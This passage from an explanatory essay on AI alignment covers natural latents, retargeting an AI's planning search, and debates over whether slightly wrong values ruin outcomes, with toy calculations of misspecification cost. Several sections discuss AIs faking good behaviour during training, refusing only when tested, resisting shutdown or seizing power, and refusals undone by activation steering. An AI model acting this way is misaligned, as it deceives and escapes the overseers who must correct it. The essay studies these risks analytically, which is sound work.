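$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building, and she doesn't realise it is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. The usual method leads to the conclusion that she prefers the restaurant.

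Suppose the joint method starts with even odds on which place Alice prefers and even odds on whether she knows about the building. Her trip to the restaurant rules out only one of the four combinations, that she prefers the bakery and knows about the building. The chance that she prefers the bakery falls from one in two to one in three. If she later goes to the bakery on a day when its courtyard is open to the street, the only combination left is that she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the building.

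Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in mazes made of blocks, some with gaps that were easy to overlook. One walker preferred a pink goal but ignored the gaps, so it could reach that goal in only one maze out of three. The usual method confidently inferred that this walker preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method correctly inferred that it preferred the pink one. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% were right about this walker, and 98% or 99% were right about the three easier walkers.

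They also give a limit on how much the observer can lose by ignoring the person's misconceptions:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \max_{s,a}\ \lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

Here $\gamma$ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps when it comes one step later, $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and the last factor is the largest gap between the true probabilities of what happens next and those the person assumes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a gap of 0.1, the limit is 9, while the best possible total is 10. So a small misunderstanding could remove nearly all of the possible reward, although the formula gives only the worst case.

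The joint method worked because the researchers specified which misunderstanding to look for. They acknowledge that hard-coding the possibilities would not be enough outside a maze. The method also requires the observer to have the relevant concept. An observer can consider whether Alice knows about the unlocked building only if the observer's own model includes the building. In the pointers problem, the observer's model may lack the concept in question.

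### Why networks have a handle for "tree"

A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything about its trees, down to each falling leaf, but no single variable in it would stand for "tree". Finding the trees would require a long, complicated rule for recognising them from the positions of molecules. Human values would be similarly hard to find in a simulation that included people.

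Wentworth pointed out in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that networks trained only to predict often represent "tree" with a single neuron, channel or direction. Since this happens with various architectures and datasets, he looked for the cause in trees themselves. The title refers to the hope that ordinary training alone might tie an AI's goal to a similarly simple representation of human values.

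His explanation is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that the world is structured so that many different minds will find the same concepts useful. *The Plan* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his research, illustrates it with a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about how they are moving. After a short time, the only facts that help any observer, even a superintelligence, to predict the gas are its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules.

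*Abstractions are not Natural* limits the hypothesis to minds that learn from similar data and are under similar pressure to save computing power. An AI with enough computing power to track every detail could do without abstractions. People who have never seen snow lack the data to form a concept of it, but Wentworth expects they would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they moved somewhere snowy.

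### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

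$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that once you know $\Lambda$, you learn nothing more about one part of the world by seeing the other. Redundancy means you can work out $\Lambda$ almost completely from either part alone. $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In the exact case, $\varepsilon$ is zero. Mediation can also be approximate, with its own error.

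The temperature of a gas is natural over two well-separated portions of it. You can measure the temperature from either portion, and once you know it, the molecules in one portion give no information about those in the other.

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. You draw one coin and toss it in two batches of five. Let $\Lambda$ be the kind of coin. Given the kind, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. You can nearly always tell the kind from either batch alone, since guessing by the side that came up more often is wrong less than 1% of the time. The average uncertainty about the kind falls from 1 bit before the tosses to 0.043 bits after one batch, so redundancy holds with $\varepsilon = 0.043$.

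Now suppose that Alice thinks in terms of the kind of coin, while Bob has never heard of kinds and describes the coin by thousands of measurements of its metal. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{Bob}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far Bob's latent falls short of perfect mediation. If it mediates perfectly, anyone who knows Bob's measurements will be uncertain about Alice's concept by at most 0.086 bits. The reason is that Bob's latent has to account for everything the two batches have in common. Both batches reveal the kind of coin, so that is one of the things they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it in some form.

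The result also shows that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use either batch of tosses itself as his latent, because once he knows a batch, looking at it again can't tell him anything new about the other. For Alice to be sure that her concept can be recovered from whatever latent Bob uses, it must be recoverable from each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin with an unknown bias, anywhere from 0 to 1, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The side that wins one batch almost always wins the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. But the winning side is not a natural latent. If you know only that heads won, the coin may land heads 55% or 95% of the time, so the first batch would still help you predict the second. The bias mediates perfectly, because once you know it, the first batch no longer helps. A batch gives only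 an estimate of the bias, so the bias is an approximate natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell describe for a loaded die and two batches of 500 rolls.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee weakens quickly when each part of the world contains little evidence. If you toss the two-kinds coin once per batch instead of five times, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the limit rises to 0.94 bits. Bob began with 1 bit of uncertainty, so this limit guarantees almost nothing. For many pairs of observations, no useful natural latent exists.

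The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two parts. An AI that predicts the relevant events much better than people do doesn't meet the first condition, at least for those events.

The theorem also sets no limit on how complicated the translation may be. In the simulated forest, for example, the positions of all the molecules determine where the trees are, so "tree" is recoverable in the theorem's sense, even though nothing in the simulation represents trees directly. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to represent natural latents directly. Among the latents that explain the connection between two parts of the world, a natural one contains the least information, so it takes the least capacity to pass along. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. *The Plan* likewise says that the mathematics covers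 *what* information a mind needs much better than *how* the mind will represent it, and an engineer with a probe needs to know how it is represented.

The theorem's uncertainty is also an average over situations that the two agents already expect, so a concept could translate perfectly in ordinary life and fail in some rare situation without raising the average much. That failure would hardly matter to two people in conversation, but a powerful planner might cause the rare situation.

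*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for having too few worked examples and for connecting the mathematics too loosely to different kinds of concept. "Chair" may be a difficult kind of concept. Office chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common physically except that one person can sit on them, so the category depends on the human body in a way that temperature does not.

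### Pointing the search at the concept

Even if engineers find the right concept in an AI, they still have to make it the AI's goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes to "just retarget the search". Engineers would locate the process the AI uses to search for plans and rewire it to search for plans that achieve the chosen concept. This would change what the AI's planner takes as input, whereas Byrnes would change how the agent values its thoughts.

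For this to work, the AI must have a usable internal concept of the target, and it must plan by a general-purpose search that can pursue any goal it is given. Wentworth thinks people have such a search, because they handle varied tasks without having a separate mental faculty for each. His examples, all things one colleague had to do at work over a couple of years, include finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and answering neighbours' complaints about a party.

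Discussion of the essay focused on this second assumption. One critic argued that blind search is too slow, so a capable AI will rely on shortcuts that suit only the goal it was trained on. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If you asked it to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its tables of solved endgames and its rules for judging who is ahead would be useless.

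Wentworth replied that a good planner can produce shortcuts for new goals. For example, it can estimate the distance to any exit of a maze by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. The first critic accepted that an AI could be built this way but still expected real systems to be much more specialised. If so, a retargeted AI might be worse at serving people than it was at its original task. Similarly, people can pursue almost any goal, but they are far better at gaining status than at constructing large cubes of iron.

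Agents that accept goals in plain English are some evidence for flexibility. They are weaker evidence for retargeting, because a network can respond flexibly to instructions without containing one separate search process that an engineer could find and rewire.

The proposal's main attraction is that it would remove the *inner alignment* problem, in which a system trained towards one goal comes to pursue another, because engineers would set the AI's goal directly. They would still have to choose the goal, and Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in an AI's own concepts than "human values". He also thinks they would have to repeat this during training, before a badly aimed AI could become dangerous. Even then, he would not want to try it on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target would mean "game over".

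*The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that the right concept may exist in the AI but be too fuzzy to serve as a target, because training sharpens a concept only as far as the task requires. For example, a model might need only a rough idea of human welfare to predict what people will write about it. A planner aiming at that concept would then be optimising the rough idea.

Retargeting is still Wentworth's aim in *The Plan*, but only after researchers understand abstraction well enough to trust what they find inside a network.

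### Yudkowsky's doubt

Yudkowsky has written that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to this claim. If it is correct, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's terms might be enormously long, and engineers would need extreme precision to install it. Wentworth thinks 99% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe in such a world. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

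Yudkowsky's reply was narrower than the original claim. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, whether a proof is easy to understand depends on what the reader finds easy, and an AI that has nothing like effort may have no such category. Yudkowsky considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective. A comment on *The Plan* makes a similar point about love and humour.

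One reader answered that an AI has to predict people, and that people's behaviour depends on what goes on inside them. Knowing the right answers helps a teacher predict the mistakes in a class's homework. Similarly, an AI can better predict what people will say and do if it explicitly represents what they value, and perhaps even what they would value if they thought about it longer. The reader added that the AI would have no particular reason to share those values.

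This is a good reply for prediction, since an outsider can learn what another species finds appealing without finding it appealing. But Byrnes's worry about "flourishing" applies here too, because the outsider lacks that species' reactions.

Another reader argued that an AI with wholly alien concepts could not understand our books and would have to rediscover science by itself. This is an argument against a total mismatch between the AI's concepts and ours, but Yudkowsky already accepts in his reply that the AI could share our physics.

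The language models in the earlier experiments do represent many value words, which favours Wentworth's view. But they learned from human writing, so they meet the similar-data condition unusually well, and an AI that learned mainly by acting in the world might not. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes it as an advantage that these models acquire such concepts early, since training can then build motives out of them. Natural selection could not do this with genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of it.

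Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed mostly about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at *any* concept its builders choose, even one the AI already has. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed much about this. He doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either, which is why he hopes for something like retargeting.

### Is "human values" a category like "tree"?

Wentworth's *What Is the Alignment Problem* (2025) considers the task of sorting objects into "bleggs" and "rubes". The task makes sense if the objects fall into two clusters. If they form a single cluster, any dividing line is arbitrary, and there is little reason to expect it to be meaningful for new objects. Whether there are two clusters depends on the objects, not on how clever the sorter is. Similarly, an AI can aim at "human values" only if there is a comparable pattern in people for the phrase to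 refer to.

The conditions for a natural latent suggest how to look for one. Let $X_1$ be everything the people of one society do and say, and let $X_2$ be the same for another society that has had little contact with the first. A latent is natural over $X_1$ and $X_2$ only if it can be recovered from either one alone. The fact that people dislike pain and love their children would probably meet this condition. How much a person owes to parents compared with strangers might not, because people in the two societies could disagree about it.

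Wentworth makes a similar distinction. He came to think it at least 85% likely that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less sure that "human values" is one, mainly because values differ so much between cultures. People can argue about how much freedom to give up for safety only because they share concepts of freedom and safety. An AI could share those concepts too, but that would not give it a concept that settles the argument, since the people arguing don't share one either.

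## Whether slightly wrong values ruin the outcome

No method described so far would give an AI exactly the concept of "human values" that people have, if people share one at all, so a lot depends on how much harm a small mismatch would do. *Value fragility* is the claim, which goes back to Yudkowsky, that if a powerful system optimises hard for slightly wrong values, the future it produces will have little or no value. In 2019 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asked exactly how complex and fragile human values are, and the debate that followed is still going on.

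### A future with one thing missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.) He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thinks it will exist only if something that inherited human values steers toward it.

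His best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values, but without the wish to avoid doing the same thing over and over, might work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it would feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. Or a mind might make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this is possible. He claimed that more than one omission would be this damaging, not that every omission would be.

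One commenter objected that boredom is not an accident of human nature, since new information helps with almost any goal. Yudkowsky had already argued in his essay that exploring is useful only up to a point, after which a mind should settle on the best option it has found and repeat it. But people want novelty for its own sake, because evolution happened to make them that way.

One could test Yudkowsky's claim on a small scale by leaving one value out of an agent's goal and letting the agent optimise as hard as it can. If people still found the results worthwhile, whichever value was missing, that would be evidence against the claim.

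### Faces and nostrils

Grace doubted that an AI's values would be wrong in the way these examples suggest. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a network that has learned from photographs of faces doesn't make that kind of mistake. Most of the faces it generates are plainly faces, though slightly different from real ones. Forgetting that consciousness is good seemed to Grace like forgetting the nostrils, an error people make when they write a description by hand. An AI that had *learned* what flourishing looks like might produce a wonderful future, though not the best one.

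Grace also thought the argument assumed an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can correct and replace them, and the outcome depends on whether they do so fast enough. Many things in the world, such as corporations and political competition, are already imperfectly aligned with human values, and laws and social pressure counter them. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) later laid out the wider argument for catastrophe in order to list its gaps. That argument's first premise is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. Without that premise, slightly wrong values are much less dangerous, because no system is trying to make the world fit them.

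The main reply to the face analogy was that a network that generates faces draws *typical* ones, whereas an agent trying to make faces would look for the most facelike thing possible. One reader suggested finding the image that most strongly triggers a cat classifier and checking whether it looks like a cat. The same reader then found a discouraging answer in research on visualising networks, where simply adjusting an image to make a network's neurons fire produces noise and nonsensical patterns.

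A defender of the analogy later pointed out that the most probable face in an image generator's latent space looks normal. A critic answered that probability is the wrong thing to maximise, because a writer who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, and the most probable essay would be a single word. Another participant doubted that any real agent chooses by maximising the activation of its own concepts, since people don't want to befriend whatever would most strongly activate their concept of a potential friend.

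The robot trained to maximise a network's score did learn to kneel, which is some evidence for Grace's view. But it had only one simulated body and a fixed scene. Grace's analogy would look much weaker if networks kept getting better at recognising faces while the images that maximised their scores remained noise. If those images instead came to look like good faces without special constraints, the critics would lose their best evidence.

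Another reader accepted Grace's reasoning for an AI whose goal is a rough copy of the intended one, but not for an AI that fakes good behaviour during training. Once it is faking, training no longer pulls its real goal toward the intended one, so the goal could be anything. A further reader worried that people don't know what they value in unfamiliar situations. A network can learn what faces look like from photographs, but there may be no finished set of human values for it to learn.

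### What counts as a small error

Wentworth replied to Grace that "small" has no meaning until someone chooses a measure of distance. Photographs of a sleeping woman and of one who has died in her sleep could be almost identical pixel by pixel. Shifting the first photograph slightly to the left may change most of its pixels, though a person would see the same picture.

The same ambiguity explains part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Grace. Leaving boredom out of a list of a hundred values changes only one item, but people would see an enormous difference in the result. Grace meant errors that *look* small to people. Wentworth allowed that value may not be very fragile by that standard, since situations that are close together in human concepts may usually be about equally good. But value is fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance, and nobody knows how to write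 the human standard down. Two futures that are close in a network's representation space may be very different to people.

Shah answered that machine learning is good at learning measures of distance. Hand-written rules for recognising images or speech would be fragile too, yet networks do both well. He blamed adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a network, on limited training data. He predicted that a network that could also touch things, hear them and see how they respond would learn nearly the same concept of a tree as people have.

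Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values. People agree on what a tree is but not on what values are. A system could also predict the world well without treating anything in it as an agent that wants things. What a person values also depends partly on what they would choose in situations that never arise.

Wentworth and Shah had a more basic disagreement about what kind of answer is useful. Wentworth compared AI safety to building the world's largest bridge, which an engineer would not do just because bridges of the standard design have usually stood up. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, not what anyone could guarantee. He conceded that things could well go badly if engineers froze an AI's learned values and then made it far more capable. He preferred an AI that tries to help, as a personal assistant can without knowing all of the employer's values.

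There would be less reason for Wentworth's worry if separately trained networks represented the same unfamiliar situations as similar that people do, including the morally important ones. Shah's optimism would be harder to justify if networks trained on richer data predicted better but their measures of similarity matched people's less closely.

### Testing similarity as people judge it

The bandit experiment in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* provides direct evidence on whether a human measure of distance helps. Wynn and colleagues reduced each agent's representation space to a table of similarities between pairs of actions, and kept the table fixed while the agent learned. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose among ten actions drawn at random from a pool of 50 and received a reward centred on the chosen action's morality score. The researchers counted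 how often the agent chose a bad action, meaning one with a morality score below 50.

The table matters because it determines what an agent learns from a mistake. If a robot steals candy and its owner objects, it should also become wary of other actions that the owner would consider similar. In the simplest case that Wynn and colleagues analysed, the agent knows the scores $y_0$ and $y_1$ of two actions and predicts the score of a new one as

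$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_g\,(y_0+y_1)}{\sigma^2 + c_p}$$

Here $c_g$ is the similarity of the new action to each old one, $c_p$ is the similarity of the old ones to each other, and $\sigma^2$ is the similarity of an action to itself. Suppose stealing candy scored −2 and stealing a bicycle −3, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c_p = 0.6$. If the agent gives stealing a wallet a similarity of 0.8 to both, as the agent's owner would, it predicts −2.5. If it gives a similarity of only 0.2, it predicts about −0.6 and may have to steal a wallet to learn the actual score.

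In such cases, the error grows as the agent's similarity judgements diverge from the person's. Misjudging how new actions relate to old ones does more harm than misjudging how the old ones relate to one another. Consistent with this, agents with human-like similarity judgements learned faster and more safely in the experiments. In the first experiments, which were simulated, the ideal similarity table came from the morality scores themselves, which made success likely. The later experiments are better evidence because people supplied similarity judgements as well as value judgements.

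The result supports Wentworth's view that the choice of measure matters, and it gives some support to Shah's hope that networks can learn a useful one. The result would have counted against both if agents with similarity judgments unlike humans' had learned just as fast and as safely. But it provides little evidence about fragility, because an agent that can choose only among ten ordinary actions can't take a slightly wrong value to an extreme.

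### How hard the system optimises

Turner, reviewing the discussion about a year later, thought people were arguing about different claims without noticing. In his view, fragility is a *sensitivity*: how much worse the outcome gets, by human standards, when something about the system changes slightly. Anyone asking about it therefore has to say what changes and how everything else works. An error in training a reinforcement-learning agent, for example, differs from an error in the finished goal that an agent maximises. The same flawed goal may be much less dangerous in a *quantilizer*, a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best.

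How much harm an AI's flaws do also depends on the surrounding society. Turner imagined recommender systems arriving in a society that already managed the effects of machine learning well. People there might have given up less of their attention to social media, so the same flaws would have done less harm. Similarly, two people could agree on how wrong an AI's values are and still disagree about whether the outcome would be ruined, because one expects a single AI to take over and maximise its values, while the other expects many limited systems that keep one another in check.

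Wentworth preferred to build these circumstances into the measure of distance. If one AI takes over, the relevant measure is probably what that AI treats as similar. If AI-run companies compete, two futures might count as close when they are equally profitable. He and Turner then largely agreed on a way to put the question. Let $u$ be what people value, $u'$ the AI's slightly different version, and $C$ the set of worlds that the AI can bring about. The cost of the error is

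$$\max_{w \in C} u(w) - u(w'), \qquad w' = \underset{w \in C}{\arg\max}\ u'(w)$$

This is the value of the best reachable world minus the value of the world the AI picks. A weak system can reach few worlds, perhaps none in which $u$ and $u'$ differ greatly. As the system becomes more capable, $C$ grows, and the same error may cause a much larger loss.

Turner's account would be wrong if a given error in a system's values did the same damage regardless of whether the system maximised its goal or settled for a decent plan, and regardless of the kind of society it operated in. The question "Is value fragile?" would then have a yes-or-no answer.

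Byrnes had suggested that an AI with slightly wrong values could also do less damage if it understood and respected people's wish to stay in control. It would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could correct it later. Turner pointed out that this is compatible with Yudkowsky's original claim, since people would still be steering the future through the AI.

### Good moral judgement as evidence

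Yudkowsky had written about a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and throws her out of it. Soares had used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could give sensible answers to most everyday moral questions, and it generally did what people meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute more optimistic.

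Barnett's argument was about specifying human values. If a model openly judges which outcomes are good, about as reliably as an ordinary person, engineers have a function they could build into another system. Understanding alone does not provide that function, because an AI that understands human values may lie about them or stay silent. Barnett thought the institute's researchers had expected such a function to be hard to obtain, and that getting an AI to pursue it was a separate problem. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the researchers had expected AI to misunderstand them. He offered to bet that models would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people do.

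Soares replied that the hard part has always been finding concepts that remain good when something optimises for them very strongly, not working out that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Answers to moral dilemmas, however good, don't supply those concepts, and Soares thinks ordinary people can't state them directly either. Careful people could specify them indirectly, by telling an AI to find out what they would want after further thought. But pointing the AI at a language model's representation of people, instead of at real people, would probably turn out much worse, because small flaws in how the model represents human reflection could grow into large differences in the result.

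Soares also recalled predicting, in 2021 or 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. If so, he learned little from GPT-4's good answers. Barnett wanted a prediction about something that people could do and models could not. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text up to 1990, when asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with an indirect scheme like coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that this was only loosely related to the ability in question.

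Barnett has the stronger argument about the genie and the broom, at least as descriptions of how AI would handle ordinary requests. But his evidence is the model's judgements about situations that people gave it, whereas Soares is concerned with situations that a powerful search would find. One could test whether this difference matters by searching harder and harder for plans that a language model rates highly, then having people closely examine the top-rated plans. If the plans got worse as the search got stronger, Barnett's function would not be good enough to build into a powerful optimiser. If they stayed good, Soares would have to explain why an even stronger search would give different results.

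### Whether people's values are fragile to one another

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) distinguishes two easily confused claims. *Value fragility* is the claim that if two agents' considered values differ slightly, a future optimised intensely for one agent's values will be worth little to the other. *Extremely non-convergent reflection* is the claim that two agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions will still differ at least somewhat after thinking them through.

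Whether people would still disagree about values after reflection is a separate question from whether small differences in values would be disastrous under strong optimisation. Perhaps nearly everyone would reach the same values, but any remaining difference would be disastrous. Or perhaps people would go on disagreeing but could live happily in one another's ideal futures. If people would go on disagreeing and small differences would be disastrous, most people should dread a future optimised for their neighbour's values.

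In an earlier essay, Carlsmith argues that the usual case for fragility does support that conclusion. It relies on an extreme form of Goodhart's law, in which a search goes so far beyond familiar situations that a high score on slightly wrong values is no longer evidence of real worth. This reasoning applies to people as well as AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a machine, and Yudkowsky treats both as ruined futures. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday cases. Taken to the extreme, however, classical utilitarianism favours a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarianism an empty one.

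Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than an AI that fills it with paperclips. If so, some differences in values don't ruin the outcome, and anyone who argues that value is fragile has to explain why an AI's differences would. One possible answer is that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

If slightly wrong values ruin the outcome, conflict could also be more likely, because a human-run future might be as worthless to an AI as an AI-run future would be to people. But an AI that could take over effortlessly might do so even if a human-run future gave it 99% of what it wanted.

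If people examined detailed futures designed around other people's considered values and found most of those futures very good, that would cast doubt on fragility, at least for the differences in values found between people. If people with opposed moral views came to agree after long, well-informed reflection, that would count against non-convergence.

### Refusing to go rogue

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) accepts the worry about fragility for AIs that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can. But Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when the essay appeared, thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to take rogue actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI would need to recognise certain actions as off limits and reject them, but its idea of the best future would not have to be perfect.

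An honest person notices that something would be a lie and doesn't say it. They don't search for the most honest action possible or try to minimise the number of lies ever told. Honesty here is a filter rather than a target, and Carlsmith suspects that a filter can tolerate more error. For example, a network can sort new photographs of cats correctly using a concept of "cat" that would produce something strange if you asked for the most catlike image possible. This answers part of the dispute about faces, since a learned concept could be good enough to use as a filter but not as a target.

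Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty" instead of honesty. Schmonesty matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI is still safe if schmonesty also rules out the lies that would help it gain power. Two honest people may likewise disagree about far-fetched cases and still both be trustworthy in an emergency.

The proposal has its own difficulties. An AI that has to earn money over ten years without breaking certain rules has a reason to look for harmful plans that the rules don't cover. A large enough gain will override refusal if the AI gives refusal too little weight, but too much weight may make the AI too cautious to be useful. An AI might also refuse only because it knows people are testing it. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the refusals of an AI whose drives nobody understands, and hopes to do so only while such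 systems help people find something better.

In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that his book with Soares doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility thesis, because present methods are too crude to produce an AI whose values are only slightly wrong. He expects an AI that learned parts of its goal roughly correctly in training but whose favourite outcomes are far from anything its builders hoped for, rather than one that has every human value except love of music. This view is closer to Soares's objection to Barnett than to the boredom example, and it doesn't show that *refusals* would fail.

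Carlsmith notes that he has seen no comparable argument that refusal is fragile. Evidence against his view would be an AI that refused to seek power in every test, without faking, and then tried to seize it in situations only slightly different from the tests. The chatbot that complied with every harmful request once researchers added a happiness direction shows that refusals can be fragile to deliberate changes to a model's activations. It doesn't show whether they are equally fragile to ordinary training errors, which researchers can study by training a model to refuse in one set of situations and testing it in increasingly different ones.

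## What an error in the target costs when it is optimized

By Turner and Wentworth's formula, the value lost when an AI maximises a mistaken goal depends on what people value and what the AI can do, as well as on the size of the mistake. Under some simple assumptions about people's values and the AI's options, a small error loses 1.5% of the value, while under others it loses all of it.

### Three small errors

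Assume first that value is linear. Each option is a point $x$, its true value is $v \cdot x$ for some vector $v$ of length one, and the options fill a ball of radius one. The best option is $v$ itself, which is worth 1. An AI that maximises along a slightly different unit vector $v'$ picks $v'$, and

$$v \cdot v' = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. An error of 10 degrees leaves 98.5% of the best result, and an error of 37 degrees leaves 80%. At 90 degrees the result is worth nothing, and at 180 degrees it is as bad as possible. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, points out that this last error takes only a minus sign in front of the goal, which is essentially a one-bit change.

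The assumption that the options form a ball matters as much as the angle. Suppose the options extend 100 times as far sideways, in the direction that $v'$ wrongly favours, as they do along $v$. The same 10-degree error then leaves only 5.7% of the best result. The AI gives sideways movement a weight of 0.17, but there is so much room to move sideways that it moves almost entirely in that direction.

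Suppose an AI has ten units of resources to divide between two goods, such as health and freedom. People need both, so an outcome is worth $\sqrt{xy}$, where $x$ and $y$ are the units given to each good. An even split is best and is worth 5. If the AI's goal counts only health, it puts all ten units into health, and the result is worth $\sqrt{10 \times 0} = 0$.

Including both goods in the goal doesn't necessarily help. If the goal is $0.51x + 0.49y$, a unit of health always scores slightly more than a unit of freedom, so the AI again puts everything into health. But if the goal multiplies the goods and only the exponents are wrong, as in $x^{0.6}y^{0.4}$, the AI splits the resources six to four and loses only 2%. This is a problem for value directions because a score along a direction is a weighted sum, which treats essential goods as interchangeable unless the network's activations have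 already combined them properly.

An error can also be confined to a single state. Suppose a million states have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a goal scores them all correctly except for one worthless state, which it overrates by 10. The average error is 0.00001. An AI that compares a thousand randomly chosen states has a 99.9% chance of missing the overrated one, and will then typically find a state worth about 0.999. An AI that compares all million states will pick the worthless one.

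### Curvature near the best outcome

The 10-degree error costs so little in the ball because value changes slowly near a smooth peak. Wentworth suggested a toy model that makes this precise. Let $w^*$ be the best world, and describe a nearby world $w$ by its distances $d_i$ from $w^*$ in several perpendicular directions. With suitably chosen directions,

$$u(w) \approx u(w^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\, d_i^2$$

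where the curvature $h_i$ measures how sharply value falls in direction $i$. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so halving an error cuts its cost to a quarter. In the ball, likewise, a 5-degree error costs about 0.4%.

Suppose the curvature is 100 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a flat one. An error that moves the AI's choice by one unit reduces value by 50 in the steep direction and by 0.005 in the flat one. Value is robust if practical limits allow the AI to move only in flat directions, and fragile if they also let it move in steep ones.

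But an error may give the AI a mistaken preference instead of moving its choice by a fixed distance. If the goal adds a small slope $\delta$ in a direction with curvature $h$, the AI moves until the slope and the curvature balance, at $d = \delta/h$, and loses $\delta^2/2h$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.00005 in the steep direction and 0.5 in the flat one. People care little about small movements in the flat direction, so even a faint mistaken preference moves the AI a long way. An engineer would therefore need to know both the curvature and the kind of error in the goal. The approximation also holds only near the peak, and the AI that put everything into health ended up far from it.

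### A guarantee and its condition

The limit on the cost of a slightly wrong goal vector in CLIP is a special case of a guarantee that holds whatever the shape of value. Suppose the AI's goal $u'$ differs from the true value $u$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every reachable world. Let $w^*$ be the best world and $w'$ the one the AI picks. Then

$$u(w') \;\ge\; u'(w') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u'(w^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u(w^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

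The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because $w'$ scores at least as well as $w^*$ on the AI's own goal. So the error causes a loss of at most $2\varepsilon$.

When an agent collects a reward at every step, the error can recur at every step. If each reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the errors add up to at most $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 2. If each reward is at most 1, the highest possible total is 100.

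The guarantee requires the error to stay below $\varepsilon$ in every state, including states nobody has tested. In the example with a million states, $\varepsilon$ is 10, so the guarantee is empty. A test on random states estimates the average error, which is very low in this example.

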